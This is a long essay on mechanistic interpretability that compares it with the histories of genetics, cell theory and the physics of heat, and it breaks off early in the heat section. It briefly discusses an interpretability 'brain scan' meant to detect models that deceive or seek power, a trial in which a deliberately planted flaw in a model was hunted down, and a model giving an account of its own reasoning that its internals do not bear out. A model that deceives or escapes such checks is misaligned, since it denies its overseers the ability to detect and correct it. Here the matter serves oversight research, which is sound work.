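# Earlier sciences of opaque systems and the prospects of mechanistic interpretability

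## What an opaque system is and what it means to explain one from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding its internal parts and working out how they interact. A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces an output, such as a label or the next word. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and there are millions or billions of them. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, but an automatic training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are good. Nobody specifies how the finished network should do its job, and for the most part nobody knows how it does it. Biologists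 were once in a similar position with heredity, and physicists with heat. Supporters and critics of interpretability both cite such cases.

A neural network is an odd case of an opaque system, because researchers can record its every weight and intermediate result. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that the central obstacle to a theory is "not opacity, but complexity". The paper is about how networks learn, but the same is true of a network that has finished learning. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the situation to a biologist knowing the precise reactions in every cell of a body and the shape of every relevant molecule. The biologist might still not know why the animal limps.

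Simon and colleagues call a system "opaque" when people cannot see into it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, call a system opaque to a person who doesn't know about the elements of it that matter to them. On their definition, the same network can be transparent to an engineer who only has to run it and opaque to a regulator who has to know when it will fail. The second sense is the useful one here, so in this section an opaque system is one whose behaviour people can observe but whose inner workings they do not understand, even if they can inspect them.

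### A clock that loses time in summer

A grandfather clock is a good first example of what it takes to understand such a system, because it is simple enough to explain completely.

Suppose the owner of a clock with a steel pendulum notices that it loses about five more seconds a day for every rise of ten degrees Celsius. This is a regularity, a dependable pattern in behaviour that does not reveal its cause. The owner can establish it with a notebook and a thermometer, without opening the case.

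Opening the clock's case reveals the mechanism. Warmth lengthens the steel rod, and a longer pendulum takes longer to swing. Each swing lets a toothed wheel advance one notch, and the wheel moves the hands. Fewer swings in a day mean fewer notches, so the hands fall behind. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that together they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. The rod, the wheel and the hands are entities, and lengthening, swinging and turning are activities. Activities matter most in this account because explaining means showing how one stage brings about the next, which a list of smaller regularities would not do. If someone cannot yet say how one stage leads to another, their description still contains black boxes, and Machamer and colleagues call it a mechanism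 sketch. Philosophers have offered other definitions but have mostly avoided laying down strict conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*.

Reduction goes one step further. In the classic account, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel worked out between the 1940s and 1960s, a scientist reduces one theory to another by deriving the laws of the first from the assumptions of the second. For the clock the derivation is short. A pendulum of length $L$ under gravity $g$ takes a time

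$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

to swing there and back. Heating steel by one degree lengthens it by about 12 parts in a million, so ten degrees lengthen the rod by 120 parts in a million. Because of the square root, the swing slows by half of that, 60 parts in a million. A day has 86,400 seconds, and 60 millionths of 86,400 is 5.2 seconds. The entry in the owner's notebook now follows from the physics of pendulums and metals.

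"Losing time" is not a term in mechanics, so the derivation also needs a statement that connects the two vocabularies: the time on the clock face is the number of swings multiplied by a fixed amount per swing. Nagel called such statements coordinating definitions, and most philosophers now call them bridge laws.

The clock is a favorable example for Nagel because it has a tidy formula at both levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* collects the objections to his account. One is that biology and neuroscience often have no full-fledged theory to derive or to derive from. Another is that any theory follows from itself, so on the bare definition every theory reduces to itself. Machamer and colleagues add that explanations in these sciences move between levels. Understanding the opening of a sodium channel in a nerve cell requires knowing its part in the nerve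 impulse, and understanding the impulse requires knowing about the channels. Still, the two accounts may be closer than their defenders suggest. Nagel himself thought scientists would have explained headaches once they had found the detailed physical, chemical and physiological conditions in which they occur, which sounds much like describing a mechanism. In a looser sense that covers both accounts, reduction means explaining a regularity of the whole by the properties and interactions of its parts.

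### Knowing the parts and understanding the whole

It is easy to confuse the claim that a system consists only of its parts with the claim that anyone who knows those parts has an explanation they can use. Both claims are true of the clock, but the second is true only because the derivation takes three lines.

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything may obey a few simple laws, but argued that this does not mean anyone could start from those laws and rebuild the world. His best example was superconductivity, the state in which some very cold materials carry current without resistance. Physicists took 30 years to explain it after they had every fundamental law they needed. Herbert Simon (1962) had made a similar point in milder terms in *The Architecture of Complexity*, an essay on what physical, biological and social systems might have in common.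 Simon wrote that the whole is more than the sum of its parts in the practical sense that inferring its properties from theirs "is not a trivial matter".

Anderson expected that deriving the behavior of the whole from its parts would be nearly impossible for complex matter. For a neural network, anyone with a computer can do it by calculating the exact output from the weights and the input. This derivation is about as strict as Nagel could have asked for, but it explains almost nothing. Someone who has followed every multiplication behind one answer still cannot say which other inputs would produce a bad one without running them, and there are far too many to run.

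Researchers lack an account short enough for a person to grasp and general enough to cover inputs that nobody has tried. Whether such an account exists for a given network is an open question, even with full access to the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

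### Neurons, features and circuits

Many of the parts from which researchers hope to build that account have names borrowed from neuroscience. An artificial neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing negative totals with zero. The number it passes on is its activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations depend on the input.

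A feature is a candidate unit of meaning inside the network, something like "curve" or "cat". A circuit is a set of features or neurons, together with the connections through which they carry out a computation. The best-known early example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues traced it. Neurons near the input respond to edges at particular angles, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and even later ones combine those into clean curves. The circuit runs through five layers and about 50,000 weights, but its discoverers could describe what it does in a few English sentences.

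Many neurons stand for more than one thing, so explaining a network takes more than patiently working out what each neuron represents. *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, elsiejang1's plain-language history of the field, gives the example of neurons that fire for cat faces, cat legs and the grilles of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

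In a toy example, two neurons store three features: cat, car and bridge. Each neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two activations together mark a point on a sheet of paper. Each feature is a direction on the sheet, 120 degrees from the other two: cat is (1, 0), car is (−0.5, 0.87) and bridge is (−0.5, −0.87). When an input contains several features, their directions add. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the two products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

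| Input contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Bridge reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bridge | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later layer recovers a single feature perfectly. When two occur together, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out, so it cannot distinguish an input with all three features from one with none. This arrangement works well only if the features seldom occur together. If each appears independently in one input out of a hundred, then only about one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any of the three contains more than one and is recovered incorrectly. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store more features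 than they had room to store separately, and likewise found that overlap worked because most features were rare.

The toy network also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. Neuron 1 goes up for cats and down for both cars and bridges, so no sensible word describes what it detects. Each of those concepts does have its own direction, which is why researchers now usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations and need a tool for finding directions. The most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. On the toy network, it would receive thousands of pairs of numbers, nearly all of them lying on three lines that fan out from the centre of the sheet. The simplest way to reconstruct those points is to use the three lines as the dictionary.

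The dictionary for a real language model is bigger. In May 2024 the company Anthropic used one with 34 million directions on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One direction was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which was active for the name, for descriptions of the bridge and even for pictures of it. When Anthropic artificially increased the feature's activation, the model's output mentioned the bridge unprompted and, at extreme settings, described the model as the bridge itself.

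Turning the feature up was an intervention, which means deliberately changing one internal part and observing what follows. Interventions are needed because a direction can correlate with cats without affecting what the network does. If adding (1, 0) to the toy network's activations makes later layers behave as though a cat were present, the direction has a causal effect. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found researchers using the word "mechanistic" in four ways, two technical and two that mainly identify a community of people. The narrowest technical use requires a causal claim of this kind, and it comes closest to what Machamer and colleagues mean by a mechanism.

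The features in the toy case are separate directions by design, but for real networks that is an assumption. Simon and colleagues list four assumptions behind work on features and circuits: that features are directions, that they have identifiable locations, that each matters on only a small fraction of inputs, and that complicated computations are built up from simpler ones. They want to use a mathematical theory to make these assumptions precise and, where necessary, to challenge them.

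### The argument from history

With so much resting on assumptions, it is natural to ask how similar bets turned out before. The argument from history, put as premises, goes roughly like this:

1. A past field managed to explain an opaque system from the inside, and it did so under certain conditions. (Its system had separable parts, say.)
2. Neural networks meet those conditions.
3. So mechanistic interpretability will probably succeed as well.

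Critics use the same kind of argument to reach the opposite conclusion. They point to a field that struggled despite having plenty of data and good instruments, argue that networks resemble what that field studied, and conclude that interpretability will probably struggle too.

The second premise is an analogy, and Herbert Simon warned that an analogy's usefulness depends on whether the similarities are significant or superficial. A quartz clock has the same face, hands and purpose as a grandfather clock, but it has no pendulum for summer heat to lengthen, so we can't infer that it will run slow in summer because a grandfather clock does. The two cases need to share the feature that produced the result in the original case, and in the history of science people often disagree about which feature that was.

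The first premise has a different problem, which is that it rests on a few cases chosen by people who knew how they had turned out. Suppose that twenty fields once expected their subject to divide into neat parts, and that five were right. If textbooks cover only those five, a reader who counts textbook cases will find that every field was right, when only one in four was. Nobody knows the real numbers. People also choose the conditions for success in hindsight. Any successful field had dozens of features that might explain its success, and an advocate can pick the ones that neural networks share. I would not reject the argument for these reasons, but a handful of cases is too few to justify the "probably" in its conclusion.

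Scholars disagree even about which episodes were successes. The standard example of a reduction is the derivation of the gas laws from the behaviour of molecules. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a complex question in what respects this and similar episodes count as reductions at all, and straightforward reductions are rare. Interpretability researchers have a similar dispute. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some now demand a complete causal path from input to output, a standard that excludes most of the field's early work.

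### When an explanation counts as a success

A feeling of having understood is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true, because false explanations can produce it too. Machamer and colleagues give the example of the physicist George Gamow, who proposed in 1954 that proteins form directly on DNA, with each building block fitting into a hole of the right shape. James Watson moved the holes to RNA, the related molecule that biochemists had found at the site where proteins form. The scheme had parts, activities and an intelligible result, but it was wrong. Most of a cell's RNA turned out to be very similar from species to species, while the DNA differed greatly, so the holes in RNA could hardly have varied enough to make such different proteins.

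A better test is whether the account of the parts lets us predict what happens under new interventions and in new situations. The account of the clock passes, because it supports two predictions that the owner could not make from the notebook. If the owner replaces the steel rod with one of invar, an alloy that expands about a tenth as much, the loss on a warm day should shrink from five seconds to about half a second. If the owner carries the clock up a mountain, where gravity is slightly weaker, it should lose time even with no change in temperature.

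*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a neural network in nearly these terms, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Practical success is weaker evidence of understanding than a correct prediction, because a team may fix a fault with a very partial idea of what caused it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes a related distinction between accuracy, which is how well an explanation fits the data its authors had, and fruitfulness, which is how well it fits data they did not have. This distinction matters in practice because two teams have already produced contradictory explanations of the same small network that both looked valid. Fitting the old data a little better will not settle such a disagreement,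 but an intervention whose result the two explanations predict differently might.

The curve detector is one of the better results by this standard. After working out the circuit, one of Olah's colleagues built an artificial version by setting the weights by hand, following the explanation and using no training. The two versions responded very similarly when the team showed them the same images. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that a wrong explanation would probably have failed, and that seems right. But it tested only one circuit in the early layers of an image classifier, which is much less than explaining a whole language model.

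### Five positions

People who argue from history about whether interpretability can get that far take roughly five positions, each with a favourite episode:

- Researchers should find the parts first, as biologists did with cells and genes, and some of them take Theodor Schwann's cell theory as the model.
- Researchers should find the laws of the whole first, as physicists did with heat and gases, which is the idea behind what Simon and colleagues call learning mechanics.
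- There may be no short explanation to find, because a network's behaviour, like a person's height, may come from a great many small causes.
- Good data and standard methods can mislead, as they have in neuroscience, so a convincing account of a network's parts may still be wrong.
- Partial knowledge can be enough, as it often has been in medicine, a view that gained ground when laboratories changed their research priorities in 2025 and 2026.

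## The argument from cells and genes: find the parts first

The best-known case for finding the parts first is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about image classifiers. It argues that several sciences changed when someone found a way to look at their subject in finer detail. Microscopes let people see cells, and cell biology followed. X-ray crystallography, which recovers a molecule's shape from the way its crystals scatter X-rays, helped reveal the structure of DNA. On this view, cell biology was more than careful zoology because it had new objects to study. Olah and colleagues wondered whether deep learning had reached a similar but more modest turning point, and asked what would happen if researchers spent thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and weights.

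They took their model from Theodor Schwann, the German physiologist who published one of the first versions of cell theory in 1839. Biology textbooks usually boil it down to three claims. The cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things. It is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism. And new cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two, but the third was badly wrong, because cells come from the division of other cells. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong claim even if it might fail like Schwann's third, so they offered three of their own:

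1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. (They called this universality, and described their evidence for it as anecdotal.)

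The programme could continue even if universality turned out to be false. Olah and colleagues compare that outcome to a world in which every species had cells with entirely different organelles and proteins. Biologists there might still study cells, but only those of a few important species.

Schwann was right that living things are made of cells but wrong about where cells come from, although he studied both questions with a microscope. His mistake also suggests, though the essay doesn't say so, that a complete catalogue of a network's features might not explain how training produces them.

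### Why start with the parts

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) gives a more technical reason. A network has far too many possible inputs to check one by one. Even a 100 by 100 pixel image, with each pixel either black or white, has $2^{10{,}000}$ versions. Programmers face the same problem when they try to understand an unfamiliar program without its source code. They manage because the program itself is a finite description of its behaviour, and because they can divide the computer's memory into variables and work out what each one means separately. Olah concludes that interpretability needs to divide a network's activations in the same way, into pieces that people can understand independently. If networks can't be divided this way, the approach probably fails.

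In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn defend one kind of evidence that a part is real. Robert Hooke had such evidence when he published his drawings of cells in 1665. He had no error bars and didn't need them. Olah and Jermyn call this evidence the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a flaw in the instrument, and so must reflect something in the object itself. It holds up even if the observer first looked at hundreds of uninteresting things and left them out.

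Olah and Jermyn think young fields need this sort of evidence because nobody yet knows which hypotheses to test. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible explanations of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. Numbers are also easy to trust too soon. Olah and Jermyn describe testing a change to how they trained feature dictionaries. The summary statistics looked promising, and the team had to inspect the features to discover that the statistics were misleading.

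The signal of structure has limits, some of which they point out. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's answer, can look structured mainly because the original image was. Even a real signal is good evidence only that something is there, and weaker evidence for any particular account of it. Hooke was looking at the empty walls of dead cork cells, and another 174 years passed before Schwann's theory.

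In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, added a practical goal. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive or to seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI scan, to diagnose a problem, treat it and then scan again. Amodei wants them to avoid training a model directly on the scan's results, because the scan would then stop being an independent check. In one trial, a team at Anthropic put a flaw into a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Amodei thought that a reliable scan was 5 to 10 years away.

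### Heredity, from ratios to a code

Heredity is the best historical case for this position, because biologists started with a puzzling pattern and found the detailed mechanism behind it. Olah and colleagues mention DNA only briefly, so the detailed comparison is not theirs.

The pattern came from Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas. His 1866 paper *Experiments on Plant Hybrids*, retranslated by Scott Abbott and Daniel Fairbanks in 2016, reported eight years of crosses. Mendel tested 34 varieties for two years and kept 22 that bred true. Accidental crosses were rare because pea flowers enclose their own pollen. Mendel dropped every character that differed only by "more or less" and kept seven with two clearly distinct forms, such as round or wrinkled seeds.

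When Mendel crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, he got only round seeds. But when he grew those seeds and let the plants fertilise themselves, they bore 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. The other six traits he studied gave ratios between 2.82 and 3.16. Mendel's explanation of this regularity fits in a small table. He assumed that each hybrid makes two kinds of pollen in equal numbers, one carrying a factor A for round seeds and the other a factor a for wrinkled ones. He also assumed that the same is true of its egg cells, and that chance decides which pollen meets which egg.

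| | Pollen with A | Pollen with a |
|---|---|---|
| **Egg with A** | AA: round | Aa: round |
| **Egg with a** | Aa: round | aa: wrinkled |

The four combinations are equally likely and three of them are round, which gives a ratio of 3 to 1. The table also implies that two out of every three round seeds are hybrids. Mendel grew 565 plants from round seeds. Of these, 372 bore both kinds of seed and 193 bore only round ones, a ratio of 1.93 to 1 compared with the predicted 2 to 1.

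Mendel then tested the explanation itself. A hybrid for both seed shape and seed colour should make four kinds of egg cell in equal numbers. To reveal them, Mendel fertilised such hybrids with pollen from wrinkled, green-seeded plants, whose factors could not mask any in the egg. The cross gave 31 round yellow seeds, 26 round green, 27 wrinkled yellow and 26 wrinkled green. The explanation had correctly predicted the result of a new intervention, the same sort of test that the pendulum clock passed in the last section. It was still only a sketch of a mechanism, because Mendel could not know what the factors physically were, as the 2026 history *100 years of the theory of the gene* notes.

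The next clue came from microscopy. Chromosomes are threadlike bodies that become visible when a cell divides. They come in pairs, and the members of each pair separate when an animal or plant makes egg cells, sperm or pollen, just as Mendel's factors had to. Sturtevant (1913), in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in Drosophila*, credits Walter Sutton with first pointing out this parallel, in 1902. The parallel could have been a coincidence, but Calvin Bridges's 1916 study of unusual fruit flies did the most to rule this out. White-eyed mothers and red-eyed fathers normally have red-eyed daughters, but roughly one daughter in 2,000 had white eyes. Bridges reasoned that such a daughter must have received both of her mother's X chromosomes because they had failed to separate, and so should have one chromosome too many, which was confirmed under the microscope.

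Alfred Sturtevant, then an undergraduate in Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory at Columbia University, had meanwhile found a way to locate genes that nobody could see. The two chromosomes of a pair sometimes swap segments before they separate. Two genes on the same chromosome are usually inherited together, but a swap between them can separate them, and this happens more often the further apart they are. According to *The Roots of Bioinformatics*, Sturtevant realised one day in 1911 that he could use how often different pairs of genes were separated to place many genes on a single line, and he spent most of the night working on it.

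Suppose, using invented numbers, that among 1,000 flies, swaps have separated genes A and B in 100 (10 per cent) and genes B and C in 200 (20 per cent). If the three genes lie on a line with B in the middle, swaps should separate A and C in a little less than 30 per cent, because a swap on each side of B brings A and C back together, and a count of A and C alone misses both swaps. If swaps in the two stretches are independent, both occur in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of flies, or 20 flies. That leaves 80 flies with a swap only between A and B and 180 with one only between B and C, so A and C are separated in 260 flies, or 26 per cent. (Double swaps are usually rarer than this in real flies, so the true figure would be between 26 and 30.) If A were in the middle instead, A and C would be separated in only 10 to 12.5 per cent. A measurement of 18 per cent would fit neither order and would be evidence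 against the genes lying on a line at all.

Sturtevant mapped six genes this way, with only counts of flies as data. But the map didn't show what a gene was or did. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* describes the gene of this period as, in practice, a conceptual tool, whatever people believed about its physical basis.

Biologists could find out what genes do by damaging them through mutation. In 1927 Hermann Muller showed that X-rays raised the rate of mutation in fruit flies more than a hundredfold. George Beadle and Edward Tatum then irradiated bread mould and looked for strains that could no longer grow on a minimal diet. One strain, which they described in 1941, grew again when they added vitamin B6, and crosses showed that it differed from normal mould by a single gene. Damage to one gene stopped one chemical step. To explain this regularity, Beadle and Tatum proposed that genes control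 enzymes, the proteins that carry out such steps.

Many biologists expected genes to be made of protein, since DNA seemed too monotonous to carry hereditary information. Frederick Griffith had found in 1928 that something in dead bacteria of a deadly strain could permanently turn a harmless strain deadly. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty purified the substance responsible and treated it with enzymes. Enzymes that break down DNA destroyed the effect, while those that digest protein or RNA did not. Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase reached the same conclusion in 1952 using a virus that infects bacteria. They labelled its DNA with radioactive phosphorus and its protein with radioactive sulphur, let it infect the bacteria, and shook off the empty virus shells in a kitchen blender. Most of the protein came off with the shells, and most of the DNA was inside the bacteria.

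A year later, James Watson and Francis Crick built their double-helix model of DNA with the help of Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images and Erwin Chargaff's finding that DNA contains equal amounts of the bases adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine. In the model, adenine on one strand pairs with thymine on the other, and guanine with cytosine, which explains the equal amounts. The model also suggests that genes copy themselves by separating the two strands and using each as a template for a new partner. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl confirmed this in 1958 by growing bacteria on heavy nitrogen and then moving them to ordinary nitrogen. After one round of copying, all the DNA had an intermediate weight, as expected if every molecule has one old strand and one new one.

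The lac operon is the part of this history that most resembles a circuit in a neural network. The gut bacterium *E. coli* makes enzymes for digesting lactose when lactose is around, and almost none when it isn't. Some mutants made them all the time. Arthur Pardee, François Jacob and Jacques Monod used bacterial mating to put working copies of the regulating gene and one of the enzyme genes into cells that lacked both. The cells started to make the enzyme and then, an hour or two later, stopped. So the regulating gene had to be producing something that switched the enzyme gene off. In Jacob and Monod's full account, published in 1961, a repressor blocks the enzyme genes, and lactose disables the repressor.

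That left the question of how a sequence of bases specifies a protein. Proteins are built from twenty amino acids, and pairs of the four bases allow only 16 combinations, so the code needed groups of at least three, which allow 64. In 1961 Crick, Sydney Brenner and colleagues found that adding one or two bases to a virus gene ruined it but adding a third nearby often restored it, as expected if the cell reads bases in threes from a fixed starting point. In the same year Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei put artificial RNA containing only the base uracil into an extract of broken cells, and got a protein made only of the amino acid phenylalanine. Biologists had worked out the rest of the table by 1966, a century after Mendel's paper.

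### What geneticists had going for them

This history supports the optimists, but less directly than *Zoom In* suggests. For most of the century nobody could see a gene. Mendel and Sturtevant inferred discrete parts from counts of whole organisms, and later researchers learned from those counts what a physical gene would have to do. Zooming in was decisive in 1953 partly because people already knew that the right molecule would have to copy itself and carry units in a line.

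Some of the conditions were also unusually good. Mendel chose traits that came in discrete forms, whereas thousands of genes shape traits such as human height. He met a mild version of this problem when he crossed two species of bean. Only one of the 31 offspring that flowered had white flowers, whereas peas would have given about one in four. Mendel suggested that flower colour might depend on several independent factors, since two would give one white plant in 16 and three would give one in 64. He admitted that he had little to support this.

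Researchers could also change one thing and leave nearly everything else alone, as Avery's team did with enzymes and Pardee, Jacob and Monod did with a single regulating gene. They kept moving to organisms that reproduce faster. Mendel's peas gave him about one generation a year, fruit flies take under two weeks, and *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes. Finally, DNA happened to have a structure from which people could guess its function almost at once, which is not true of most proteins or most of the brain.

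Neural networks easily meet the condition of speed and cost, because a researcher can copy one exactly and run it millions of times. The other conditions are harder to judge without looking at what researchers have found.

### Curve detectors

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are the optimists' best early example. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and said researchers could use the same arguments to test other features.

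Four of them concern what makes the neurons fire. When the team generated images to excite a neuron as much as possible, the images contained curves. The photographs that excited it most contained curves at the expected angle. The neuron responded to artificial curves near that angle, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the team slowly rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, that neuron's activation fell and the next neuron in the family became more active. Several of these methods come from research on animal vision.

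The other three arguments depend on the weights, which biologists studying a brain would like to have. The fifth is that positive weights from earlier, cruder curve detectors lie along the shape of a curve, so the neuron checks each point on the curve for a matching tangent, while detectors for opposing angles have negative weights. The sixth is that later neurons use the curve detectors in sensible ways, such as building circles and spirals. The seventh is the handmade copy described in the last section.

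Together these make a strong case, though Olah and colleagues concede that they can't exclude some rare second cause of firing, and that many smaller weights have no known role. The weights of a curve detector, laid out as a picture, look like a curve. This is the closest interpretability has come to finding something like the double helix, whose structure strongly suggests its function.

Other features in the same network were less obvious but still made sense. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. The neurons turned out to help find the edges of objects, especially against a blurred background.

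Not all neurons in InceptionV1 behave like this, though. Olah and colleagues traced how one neuron detects cars from windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads its car feature across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This spreading, called superposition, makes circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. So Mendel's first condition, discrete units, failed for neurons even in InceptionV1, the field's showcase. To judge whether it holds for features, we have to examine the dictionaries that researchers have used to find them.

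### Tracing a language model

The most ambitious test of the biological approach so far came from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model the company had released the year before. They compare features to cells, but add that features, unlike cells, are not well defined.

The researchers first trained a second network to imitate the output of Haiku's neurons using a dictionary of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they used this replacement to calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word. The result is an attribution graph, a kind of wiring diagram for one answer. The full graph is too large to read, so they removed the less important parts and grouped similar features by hand. Finally, they changed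 some of the graph's features in the real model and checked whether the output changed as predicted.

A simple example is the prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route explained only part of how the model reached its answer.

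More surprisingly, when Haiku was writing a rhyming poem and had finished a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the next line. The team had expected Haiku, which produces one word at a time, to improvise until it reached the rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which could mean that Haiku does not always plan or that the dictionary lacks the relevant features.

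To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. When the team asked how it had got 95, it described the textbook method of carrying the one, so asking alone would not have revealed these pathways. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. Replacing it with a feature for 9 plus 9 changed the year Haiku gave to 1998. The feature looks like the kind of part Olah and colleagues hoped for in 2020, one that researchers could recognise from one context to the next.

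The circuit most like the lac operon concerns questions that Haiku can't answer, though Lindsey and colleagues don't make that comparison. Features for "can't answer" are active by default in conversations, and features for well-known people suppress them. As with lactose, the behaviour depends on switching off something that would otherwise block it. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the team turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random. The circuit also helps explain a mistake Haiku made without intervention, when it credited the researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other people. His name was apparently familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features. Suppressing the "known answer" features eventually made the model decline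 instead.

The evidence for Haiku is weaker in places. Pardee, Jacob and Monod got their result by adding ordinary working genes, whereas Lindsey and colleagues often had to push features far beyond their normal levels. To make Haiku produce a synonym where the prompt asked for an opposite, they used six times the natural activation. Such an intervention shows that a feature can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use. Turning on the "unknown name" features also failed to stop the model from answering about Michael Jordan, although the circuit implies that it should have helped. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism.

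These examples were also the successful ones. The team estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They had no fixed standard for "satisfying", so the figure is rough, but reporting it was unusually candid in a field that mostly publishes its best examples. Mendel's 3 to 1 ratio, by contrast, held for all seven characters he tested, though he had chosen them for their clarity.

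In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain what goes wrong in the other cases. The method takes the model's attention (the process that moves information between words) as given, so it often misses the reason for an answer. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how B came to be marked that way. The replacement also makes errors. The largest version they trained for a smaller research model predicted the same next word as the original on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest cases. The graph for any single prompt includes a correction for these errors, but nobody can interpret the correction. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, nearly everything in the relevant part of the graph was correction, and the team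 couldn't trace why the model refused.

The problem with the units themselves is more worrying for the comparison with genes. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary gives researchers a different set of features, unlike better microscopes, which showed biologists the same cells more clearly. The team worked around this by grouping features by hand, which works for a case study but means that the researcher partly decides what the units are.

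Lindsey and colleagues are therefore cautious about the scan that Amodei wants. They expect the current method to miss important safety problems quite often, so finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

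## The argument from heat and gases: find the laws of the whole first

Physicists learned a great deal about heat before they agreed on what it was. By 1865 they had precise laws for gases and engines, but a respectable scientist could still doubt that atoms existed. Simon and colleagues want a similar theory for neural networks. It would start with training, describe it through averages over many weights and examples, and make numerical predictions that experiments could refute. They call it learning mechanics, and hope it will be the physics of deep learning, with interpretability as the biology.

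Their paper, from April 2026, offers five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. In a deep linear network, for example, where each layer only multiplies and adds, training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later.
- Networks become simpler as they approach infinite size. In an infinitely wide layer, a theorist can follow the whole population of neurons and ignore what each one is doing.
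- Some overall measurements follow simple laws. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a network's error to its size, its data and the computing power that goes into training it.
- Theorists are learning to separate the effects of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. As a result, engineers can find a good setting on a small network and reuse it on a large one.
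- Very different systems often behave alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

Simon and colleagues mention steam engines and gas laws only briefly, so most of the comparison below with the history of heat is not theirs.

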